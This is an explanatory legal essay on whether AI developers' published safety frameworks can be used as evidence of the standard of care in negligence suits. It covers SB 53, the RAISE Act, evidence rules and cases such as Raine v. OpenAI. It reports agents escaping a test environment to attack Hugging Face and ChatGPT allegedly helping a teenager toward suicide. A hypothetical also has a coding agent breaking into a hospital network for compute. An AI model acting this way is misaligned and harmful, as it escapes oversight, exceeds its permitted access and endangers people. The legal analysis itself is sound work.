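# Published AI Safety Frameworks as Evidence of the Standard of Care in Tort Litigation

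## What are published safety frameworks, and why might they matter in a lawsuit?

A safety framework is a document that explains how an artificial intelligence (AI) developer will test for, reduce and respond to severe risks from its models. Some developers have published them voluntarily since 2023, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Some legal writers think these documents could also be used in tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. When an AI system causes an injury, a court has to decide how careful the developer should have been, and it may judge the developer by the promises in its published framework.

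Published safety frameworks could help courts decide cases about injuries from new AI systems. Fathom, an organization that works on AI governance, describes the precedent on such injuries as thin. It also worries that judges and jurors without technical training will have to add to that precedent by evaluating, years later, choices that engineers made in a young and messy field. A framework gives such a court a dated statement, from people who knew the technology, of the dangers they foresaw and the precautions they meant to take. But the defendant wrote that statement and chose what to put in it, which causes much of the dispute over its legal weight.

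California has already sued an AI developer over an alleged gap between its words and its conduct. In November 2026, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a lawsuit against OpenAI. The previous July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models had reached the public internet and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies." These are only allegations so far. The state seeks penalties and court orders rather than compensation for an injury, and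 the two statutes in the complaint's title concern unfair competition and public nuisance. A private plaintiff would have to make the same comparison of words and conduct as part of a tort claim.

### Inside a framework

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had agreed to publish one, and four more joined later, so some had not kept their promise. The documents differ in length and firmness, but every one METR studied in its first comparison, in August 2024, relied on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra safeguards.

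Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the parts typical of a published safety framework. The current version, 3.1, is dated April 17, 2026.

Google DeepMind's framework starts from categories of severe risk. Since the September 2025 revision, these have been misuse (a model that helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction, mount a cyberattack or manipulate people on a large scale), AI research (a model that speeds up or automates the development of stronger models) and misalignment (a model that works against human control). Within these categories, the company sets "critical capability levels," at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards. Version 3.1 added a lower tier of "tracked capability levels." According to the summary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching one of these triggers proportionate assessment and mitigation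 for risks that are significant but not yet critical.

The company runs early-warning evaluations, which are tests meant to catch a dangerous ability before it fully develops. In a post on the 2025 revision, Google DeepMind (2025) described a wider assessment built around those tests, in which the company systematically searches for risks, analyzes what the model can do, and explicitly decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That decision is relevant to a negligence case because the court asks a question close to the one the company has committed to answering beforehand.

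Some safeguards protect the model from theft, and others limit what users can get a released model to do. For misuse risks, version 3.1 raised the standard of security against theft to a level that adds defenses against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that an internal governance body must review and approve a written safety case (an argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough) before any broad release. According to the same summary, the company says that some of its monitoring tools are still in development and that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

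On September 1, 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. This rating means that Astra could, with suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating, and the framework calls for stronger safeguards for models that do.

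Some promises in these frameworks are easier for an outsider to check than others. If a framework says that a named body must approve each model before release, an outsider can check the record for an approval dated before the release. A promise of "proportionate" mitigation is harder to check because there is much room to disagree about what counts as proportionate.

### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is a disclosure law that requires developers to publish safety information but leaves most of the content to them. It is deliberately narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, as *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins 2025) recounts. Critics had objected, among other things, that SB 1047 would create new liability for harms from AI. Newsom signed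 SB 53 in September 2025.

The statute requires a framework only from large frontier developers. Its full text, included in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

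Each of them must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one on its website, and must describe in it how it approaches ten matters:

- building recognized standards and industry best practices into the framework
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them
- applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments
- reviewing assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
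- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- revisiting and updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing itself internally so that all this happens
- managing risks from its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around human oversight

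All of this concerns "catastrophic risk," which the statute defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

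This is an awkward fit for tort law. The AI injury suits that have reached court so far include *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother blames a role-playing chatbot for her son's suicide. Fathom notes that the court let a negligence claim go forward. SB 53 does not require developers to address harm of that size in their frameworks. A framework is likely to help plaintiffs most after the kind of event it was written for, such as an attack by escaped agents, and to help the parent of one injured user much less.

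A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This should create a record of dated versions with the company's stated reasons for each change, and a plaintiff would need to know which version applied on the date at issue. OpenAI, for example, was rewriting its framework by August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

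When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. A large developer's report must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. A plaintiff will want both documents, because the framework describes what the company intends to do and the transparency report gives its account of what it did for a particular model.

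SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents as needed to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. It must also send summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. It must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovery and, if lives are in imminent danger, to a suitable authority within 24 hours. SB 53 exempts these filings from California's public records law. A plaintiff would therefore start with the published documents and have to fight for access to the rest. Even the Attorney General, who has subpoena power, complains in the OpenAI case of receiving little more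 than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a misleading safety statement that the act forbids. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Whether an injured person can use a violation in a private lawsuit is a separate and contested question. Even for a company at the bottom of the statute's revenue range, $1 million is only 0.2 percent of one year's revenue. Damages after a disaster could be many times larger than the penalty, which is one reason the tort question gets so much attention.

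In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had failed to keep its own safety commitments when it released a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputes the claim. Under SB 53, the dispute was about whether the company had broken the law, whereas a year earlier it would have been about the company's good faith.

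### New York and the federal question

New York has a similar statute, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the final version requires large frontier developers to implement, publish and follow a framework, much as California's law does.

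The amendments brought New York's law closer to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the main changes were that New York adopted California's $500 million revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. One potentially important difference is that the act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority as broad. If the office wrote detailed rules on what frameworks must contain, New York developers would have less freedom to decide that themselves.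 It is too early to know whether the office will try, or how far its power extends.

Federal law could still override, or "preempt," both statutes if it conflicts with them or if Congress so decides. As of early December 2026, no federal statute does. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists three main attempts by the executive branch over the past year to displace state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. In March, the White House recommended a "minimally burdensome national standard" to Congress. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override some state AI laws by implication. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power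 to do this, and no court has settled the question.

Congress can override state AI laws, but its plans for doing so have changed. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. In November Trahan called instead for a federal "floor" that would let more protective state laws survive. That version's prospects will probably improve when Democrats take over the House in January.

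H.R. 9925 would preserve generally applicable law, which seems clearly to include the ordinary law of negligence. For lawsuits, that clause may matter more than the bill's headline provision. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, so Congress could remove the state duty to publish and follow a framework while still leaving an injured person free to sue for negligence and cite any frameworks developers had published by then.

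### Negligence and the price of precaution

Negligence is the tort of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff must establish that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. A safety framework is relevant mainly to breach. To decide whether there was a breach, a court compares what the defendant did with the standard of care, which is the level of care the law expects of a reasonable person or company in the defendant's position.

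Taking a risk is negligent only if the risk is unreasonable. Fathom gives the example of driving at night, which is risky but normally reasonable. It becomes unreasonable when the driver goes far over the speed limit on a winding residential road. To decide whether a risk was reasonable, courts weigh how likely the harm was, how severe it would be, and how burdensome the missing precaution would have been.

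Judge Learned Hand turned this into algebra in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor with nobody aboard to look after it. Call the cost of a precaution B, the probability of harm without it P, and the size of the loss L. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

B < P × L.

Suppose a developer is testing a model with strong hacking skills, and an independent monitor on the test environment would cost $200,000. The monitor would eliminate a 1 percent chance that the model escapes and does $50 million of damage. The expected loss without it is 0.01 × $50 million, or $500,000, which is more than the monitor costs, so a reasonable developer would buy it. If the chance of escape were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be only $50,000, and the developer could reasonably go without the monitor.

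Precautions seldom remove a risk entirely, so the cost of a precaution should be compared with the expected loss it would prevent. If the same $200,000 monitor only reduced the chance of escape from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, it would prevent an expected loss of $100,000, and the formula would no longer require it.

Jurors do not usually work from numerical estimates of risk and cost, and in AI cases they would have trouble finding any. If a disaster would cause $1 billion in losses, the property-damage threshold in SB 53, a $200,000 precaution is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of that disaster by more than 1 in 5,000. Nobody can currently measure the probability of an AI catastrophe that precisely.

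The cost can also be high. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 uses about 20 percent more computing, according to Constantin, and on a large training run that costs far more than $200,000.

A framework can help a plaintiff because a developer that names a risk in it will find it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen that risk. Listing a safeguard at least suggests that the developer considered it feasible and worth the cost. Both points help a jury that has no numbers for the formula, although neither supplies one.

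### What the statutes leave open

Neither SB 53 nor the current RAISE Act specifies how safe a developer has to be. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that SB 53 does not specify which standards or methods go into a framework, but holds a company to those it writes down. Legislators also dropped the outside audits that an earlier version of the bill required.

Two developers of equal size with equally capable models could make different commitments in their frameworks. The first might commit to have outside experts test every model for cyberattack skills, and to hold back any model that crosses a stated threshold until two named safeguards are working. The second might commit to have its own staff consider the results of internal tests and respond as appropriate. Both would have described their approach to thresholds, safeguards and third parties, even if the second wrote only that it uses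 third parties where it sees a need. If both then released a model without outside testing, the public would run the same risk from each, but the first developer would have broken its framework and would risk a penalty, while the second would probably have complied fully with the law.

A large developer must still address at least the ten listed matters, so a framework that omitted internal use, for example, would not comply. But the list sets no minimum level of protection for any of them.

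The legislature wrote in its findings that the act was intended to create more transparency, but that collective safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. It did not define due care, and near the end of the act it added that the new duties supplement those under other law and do not limit existing rights or remedies. Judges and jurors therefore decide the level of care case by case under the ordinary law of negligence, and a developer's framework is one of the few documents that state such a level.

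## Can a developer's own framework be used to show that it was careless?

Usually it can. In most American courts, a plaintiff may show the jury a safety rule that the defendant wrote for itself and broke, and the jury may treat the violation as evidence of carelessness. The jury may also decide that the rule went beyond reasonable care, in which case breaking it was not negligent.

In September 2025, before SB 53 became law, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that the bill left out SB 1047's liability provisions but would still create a public record of developers' safety policies. Judges and juries could consult that record when deciding what counts as reasonable care in AI development.

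Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, gives a fuller version of the argument as a warning to companies. Och, a litigator at Hogan Lovells, argues that because there is no single federal standard of care for AI, courts will have to assemble one from industry practice, internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony. Defendants will say that no settled standard existed when they acted, and plaintiffs will cite what the company wrote about itself. Language meant to signal a commitment to best practices may then become a "self-imposed duty" that the company failed to meet. Och still advises companies to have AI policies, but to make them realistic and follow them.

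"Self-imposed duty" could mean two things in law. Usually the developer already owes a duty of reasonable care, and its broken promise is only evidence that it breached that duty. Occasionally a promise creates a duty the developer would not otherwise owe, but this is much harder to prove.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* goes further, claiming that SB 53 itself gives developers a duty of care over catastrophic risks, and that courts and regulators can judge whether they meet it. That is true of the Attorney General's power to seek penalties, but it overstates how much the act helps an injured person. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that the law creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause, so an injured person has to rely on ordinary tort law. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*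 (2026), argues that negligence should be the main part of that law because it is flexible enough for models that do so many different things. Courts have been deciding negligence cases about companies that broke their own rules for well over a century.

### Getting the framework into evidence

A plaintiff first has to overcome the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true, because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. A document on a company's website is such a statement.

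The hearsay rule has little force against a developer's own framework. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), a statement offered against a party is not hearsay if that party made it, authorized someone to make it, or employed the person who made it and the statement concerned that person's job. California's Evidence Code reaches much the same result through exceptions to the hearsay rule. The usual concern that a party cannot cross-examine the speaker carries little weight when the party is the speaker. A plaintiff who quotes "we will test every model before release" also usually wants to prove only that the company made the promise, and a statement offered for that purpose is not hearsay.

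Only the developer's opponent can use this route. A developer that offers its own test report to prove that the tests went well is relying on its own out-of-court statement. It needs another basis for admitting the report, such as testimony from the people who ran the tests or proof that the report is a routine business record.

The date of the document also matters. Federal Rule 407 bars a plaintiff from proving negligence with safety measures that the defendant adopted after the injury, since companies might otherwise hesitate to fix a danger. Courts often apply the rule to revised policies. If a developer began to promise outside testing a month after its model attacked someone, the victim could not use the new promise to show that the old practice was careless. The victim could still use it for another purpose, such as rebutting a claim by the company that outside testing was not feasible.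 OpenAI's rewriting of its framework after the attack on Hugging Face could raise this problem.

A judge may also exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. Developers can reasonably argue that jurors might mistake a framework for the legal standard of care, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks. Judges normally deal with this kind of risk by telling the jury what the document can and cannot prove, and most would probably do so here.

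### How much a company's own rules count

California's leading case is *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968). A police car answering an emergency call collided with another car at an intersection, killing the other driver. The driver's family offered as evidence police department bulletins on how officers should drive on such calls, but the trial judge excluded them. The California Supreme Court held that the judge was wrong to do so. It reasoned that an employer's safety rule reflects an informed judgment about which precautions are feasible without interfering too much with the work. The jury could consider the bulletins as evidence of what due care required but did not have to treat them as the standard.

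In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court considered the opposite danger, that a jury would give such rules too much weight. Ruth Ann Wright had slipped on a puddle at a Wal-Mart. The parties agreed to put the store's manual in evidence, and the trial judge told the jurors that breaches of its rules tended to show the degree of care that Wal-Mart itself recognized as ordinary. Wright won, but the Supreme Court ordered a new trial because of that instruction. The standard of care is objective, so it does not depend on what the defendant thought was ordinary. Wal-Mart might have chosen to do more than the law required, or written a rule about spills to keep the store attractive. The court also worried about discouraging companies from adopting good rules, an objection that recurs in the debate about AI frameworks.

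In *Wright*, the manual was in evidence, and the court did not say that jurors should have ignored it. So in an Indiana trial over an AI system, the plaintiff's lawyer could probably read the developer's framework aloud and argue that a careful company would have followed it. But the judge could not tell the jury to treat the framework as the developer's own definition of ordinary care.

New York is stricter. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a woman sued after another audience member fell against her while returning to his seat in the dark. She pointed to the opera house's own rules for helping people to their seats. New York's highest court held that a company is not liable for breaking an internal rule that requires more than ordinary care. A New York judge may therefore have to decide whether a framework goes beyond ordinary care before the jury can count a breach against the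 developer. It is unclear how a judge would draw that line, because there are plenty of earlier cases about slippery floors but almost none about testing whether a model can evade its monitors.

Virginia's courts have traditionally gone further still and refused to let plaintiffs use a company's private rules to set the standard of care.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes the common law in its Restatements. Under a comment on section 13 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a jury may hear evidence that a defendant departed from its own standards, because the departure can bear on whether the defendant knew of the risk and could have taken the precaution. The comment does not, however, bind a defendant to a higher standard than everyone else because it adopted a demanding rule. Most states have similar law, including California, where many of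 the leading developers have their headquarters. If the plaintiff was hurt elsewhere, another state's rule may apply.

Police departments and stores write bulletins and manuals for the staff who have to follow them, while AI developers write frameworks partly for customers, investors and governments. A developer could therefore argue that parts of its framework were never operating rules. That argument would be awkward for a company covered by SB 53, because the law requires the company to implement its framework and comply with it.

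The same company might argue instead that it wrote the framework only because the law required it to, so the document is no evidence of what it thought prudent. This argument is weaker where the framework promises a particular test, because SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to the developer. Such a promise was voluntary, so the reasoning in *Dillenbeck* fits it fairly well.

### A skipped test and a damaged hospital

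Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for hacking ability before employees use it widely. When one model finishes training late, managers skip the test to save time and let engineers use the model as a coding agent with internet access. While looking for more computing power for a task, the model breaks into a hospital's network and corrupts its scheduling and records systems. The hospital cancels operations for six days, spends $6 million on repairs, and sues for negligence.

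The hospital has to show that harm of this general kind was foreseeable. As Och explains, courts often ask whether a reasonable company would have anticipated the category of risk, even if nobody could have predicted the particular event. A developer that planned to test its models for hacking ability knew that they might have it. Its lawyers could reply that the test was meant to address criminals misusing a released model, or billion-dollar catastrophes, and that nobody was thinking of a coding agent getting into a hospital's systems. The strength of that reply depends on the framework's wording. A company covered by SB 53 must also address risks from its internal use of models, and after writing about those risks, it would struggle to call this accident unforeseeable.

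The promise is also good evidence that the test was feasible, especially if the developer's transparency reports show that it ran the same test on earlier models. The developer might answer, for example, that the new model recognized the old test as a test, so the results would have meant little, and that a better test would have taken two months to build. That could be a serious defense, but the developer would need records showing that someone considered the problem at the time and chose a sensible substitute.

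Breach is harder to prove, because a jury still has to decide whether skipping the test was unreasonable. Suppose the test would have cost $500,000, including the delay, and that a break-in of this kind would cause an average of $50 million in total damage to everyone affected. The hospital's expert estimates that testing would have cut the chance of a break-in from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The test would have prevented an expected loss of 0.015 × $50 million, or $750,000, which is more than it cost. The developer's expert thinks the chance would have fallen only to 1.5 percent. On that estimate, the test would have prevented an expected loss of $250,000, which is less than it cost, so skipping it was reasonable.

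The jury cannot tell from the framework which expert is right, but the hospital can use it to argue that the developer, which knew more about its models than either expert, had already decided that the test was worth the money. The developer can reply, using the reasoning in *Wright*, that it made the promise for commercial reasons, such as to reassure business customers. That is a fair point, but commercial motives can also make a framework too weak. A company that expects strangers to bear much of the damage may spend too little on preventing it, so its own rules could easily fall below reasonable care.

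The developer could also admit that it skipped the test but argue that it took other precautions, such as limiting the model's internet access and having staff monitor what the model did. The law requires reasonable care, and there may be several ways to meet that standard. If the jury thinks those precautions were about as good as the test, it can find for the developer even though the developer broke its promise to run the test. The developer could also raise defenses that don't depend on the framework, for example by showing that rival developers ran no such test or that the test would not have caught the problem.

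The framework would also help the hospital's lawyers find better evidence. If the developer promised that a safety committee would review each test result, the lawyers can demand the result and the committee's minutes. A missing report confirms that nobody ran the test. A manager's message saying the test could wait because a rival was about to release a model would probably hurt the developer more than anything in the framework.

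This depends on how specific the promise was. If the framework had promised only "appropriate evaluations at appropriate times," it would still show that the company knew about the risk. But the hospital would have trouble showing that the company had departed from the framework, and its case on breach would rest almost entirely on expert testimony and internal messages.

Ramakrishnan proposes a change to negligence law that would make a developer's framework less important in some cases. When a model behaves much as a human criminal would, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, courts would let the plaintiff reach the jury without further evidence of breach. Product liability law already has a similar rule for malfunctions. A model that breaks into a hospital's network seems to qualify, so the hospital could get to trial even if the developer had published no framework.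 Until courts adopt this rule, however, the hospital will need evidence of what the developer did wrong.

### Can a promise create a duty?

In the hospital case, the developer was running the model itself. People who create a risk of physical harm generally owe others reasonable care, so the hospital would probably not need the framework to establish a duty. The hospital might need the framework if a criminal had used the developer's released model to attack the network, because the developer could then argue that it had no duty to protect strangers from its customers. The hospital might reply that the developer took on such a duty when it promised to watch for hackers and close their accounts.

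Under the law of voluntary undertakings, someone who undertakes to provide a service to another person, and should recognize that the service is necessary for that person's protection, must perform it with reasonable care. Under section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the provider is liable for physical harm if its carelessness increased the risk or if the person was harmed by relying on the service. Under section 324A, the provider can also be liable to third parties if its carelessness increased the risk to them, if it had taken over a duty that someone else owed them, or if they were harmed because they or the person it was serving relied on the service.

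Most people injured by an AI system would have trouble showing reliance. The hospital's managers had probably never read the framework, and they did not rely on it in deciding how to protect their network. A parent whose child used a chatbot would seem to have a stronger case. If the company promised to alert parents when a child seemed suicidal, and a mother stopped checking her son's conversations because she trusted the alerts, she would have relied on a service meant to protect him.

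Without reliance, the plaintiff usually has to show that the broken promise increased the risk, and failing to make things safer may not be enough. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a motorcyclist injured at a dangerous intersection sued companies that had agreed to install a traffic signal there as a condition of a building project but had not yet done so. The California Supreme Court ruled for the companies because their delay had left the intersection no more dangerous than before. A developer that broke a promise to monitor hackers would likewise argue that it had not increased the risk. The hospital could answer that the developer had released the dangerous model in the first place, perhaps only because monitoring was supposed to make the release safe. That distinction is sensible, but it relies as much on the release as on the promise, so the claim becomes one of ordinary negligence.

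Courts also look at what the company undertook to do. In *Doe I v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), workers at Wal-Mart's foreign suppliers sued over its code of conduct for suppliers, which provided for factory inspections. The federal appeals court in California held that Wal-Mart had reserved the right to inspect but had not promised the workers that it would. A claim based on a framework full of phrases such as "we may" and "we aim to" would probably fail for the same reason. Even a firm promise to the public at large is quite different from a service to a particular person, and both sections of the Restatement cover only physical harm to people or property. For these reasons, a voluntary undertaking seems likely to be a backup argument in most AI cases.

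### *Raine v. OpenAI*

A pending California case shows how both sides can use a developer's own statements. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for negligence, strict product liability and wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family, gave him information about methods of suicide and offered to help write a suicide note.

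The parents argue that OpenAI fell short of its own safety process. According to their complaint, Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o up to May 13, 2024, a day before a Google event, and OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time, and they quote an employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process." They also cite OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which they say required extensive evaluation by highly qualified experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems.

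The framework is probably one of the weaker parts of this argument. OpenAI wrote the early version to deal with catastrophic risks and promised to publish its risk ratings in a scorecard. The August 2024 scorecard for GPT-4o covered cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own, but it had no category for suicide or self-harm. GPT-4o's overall rating was "medium," and the parents themselves describe the promise of outside auditors as applying to high-risk systems, so OpenAI can argue that the promise did not cover GPT-4o. Even if the company rushed these tests, the parents would have to explain how better tests of hacking or weapons knowledge would have protected their son.

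The allegation about the schedule does not depend on the framework. If OpenAI planned months of testing, including tests of how the model handled distressed users, and then allowed a week, the original plan is evidence of how much testing the company thought it needed. In the complaint, the parents attribute the one-week figure to "reports." A newspaper's account of what an employee said is itself hearsay, even if the employee's own words would be admissible against OpenAI. To prove the allegation, the parents will need testimony from the employees or the company's internal records.

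OpenAI's test scores are more concrete evidence for the parents. In August 2025 OpenAI published results for its next major model, GPT-5, along with new results for GPT-4o. The parents infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o with single questions, on which it scored 100 percent in a category covering instructions for self-harm. When OpenAI tested it in longer conversations, the score fell to 73.5 percent. Teenagers who confide in a chatbot have long conversations, so the second test is much closer to what happened to Adam. It suggests that a more realistic method was feasible by 2025, but the parents will need to show that a careful developer would have used one in May 2024.

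The parents also rely on OpenAI's written instructions for ChatGPT's behavior. From 2022, these required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. Days before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI replaced them with a longer set of rules, the Model Spec. Under the new rules, ChatGPT should offer crisis resources but not "change or quit the conversation." The parents argue that the old rule proves OpenAI knew of a safer design and could provide it. They add that ChatGPT automatically refused requests for copyrighted text.

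This argument differs from the one in *Dillenbeck* because OpenAI openly changed its rule rather than breaking it. A company may have good reasons for such a change, since abruptly refusing to talk to a suicidal person could also do harm, and a jury might think the new approach more humane. The parents acknowledge that the version in force when Adam died still said ChatGPT must not "encourage or enable self-harm." If the conversations went as they allege, ChatGPT did not behave as OpenAI's rule required. That is good evidence that the product failed, but it does not by itself show that anyone at OpenAI was careless.

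OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a news report, says the company defended the release of GPT-4o by saying the model had passed thorough mental health testing. The company also cited its terms of use, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. It argued that Adam had misused the product and that the suit was blocked by Section 230, a federal law that shields online platforms from many claims over content. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

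OpenAI had already said publicly that more than 100 outside testers had access to GPT-4o for months before its release, in *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its April 2025 account for an international reporting program. This and the parents' claim could both be true, since outsiders may have spent months on early versions while OpenAI's own team had a week with the nearly finished model. The scorecard would help OpenAI show that it had a testing process, but resolving a claim about mental health testing would require records of those specific tests.

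After Adam's death, OpenAI added parental controls and other safeguards. California bars the use of later safety measures to prove negligence, so his parents could not use these changes for that purpose. They might be able to use them to support their strict liability claims, because the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the ban does not apply to strict liability.

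The Raines' case is now part of a larger proceeding. At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy ordered that 13 suits over ChatGPT's alleged effects on mental health be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) gives the number as 12 and reports that they were still pending in May. Coordination lets the plaintiffs share discovery, so evidence about GPT-4o's testing could help many families.

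Other plaintiffs have since made similar allegations. In June 2026, the plaintiff in *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeated the claim that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing into one week. The *Madison Askins Complaint* (2026), filed in federal court in July over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that OpenAI had reduced its safety testing in the months before. OpenAI's terms of use would be a weaker defense in that case, because the victims were not parties to the gunman's agreement with OpenAI.

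## Can other developers' frameworks set the benchmark?

When a developer promises very little in its framework, a plaintiff has little to quote against it and may point to its rivals' practices instead. If most of them test new models for hacking ability and the defendant did not, the plaintiff can argue that a careful company would have run the test.

Courts allow litigants to argue that other developers' frameworks set the benchmark, under the rules on industry custom (what firms in the same line of business usually do). The argument probably works for a few broad practices, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release. It is much weaker on the details, because developers' frameworks differ greatly.

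### How courts use custom

Under section 13 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, following the custom of others in like circumstances is evidence that a defendant was careful, and departing from it in a way that increased the risk is evidence of negligence. In either case, the jury may still reach the opposite conclusion. New Mexico's standard jury instruction, published by NMOneSource, similarly treats compliance with industry customs or standards as evidence of ordinary care that "is not conclusive."

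Custom helps jurors with practical questions they would struggle to answer alone. If many competitors take a precaution, it is evidently workable and affordable, and the defendant could easily have learned about it.

Both sides wanted to use this kind of evidence in *Ludman v. Davenport Assumption High School* (2017). Spencer Ludman, a visiting baseball player, was standing in an unfenced gap in the dugout when a foul ball fractured his skull. His lawyers relied partly on two recommendations that the school had no legal duty to follow. A standards organization had advised fencing the whole opening of a sunken dugout, and a national school federation had advised placing dugouts 60 feet from the foul line, but this one was 30 feet away. The Supreme Court of Iowa held that Ludman had enough evidence to go to the jury. It ordered a new trial, however, partly because the jury was entitled to know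 what similar schools actually did, and the trial judge had not let the school show pictures of dugouts at nine other schools in its conference.

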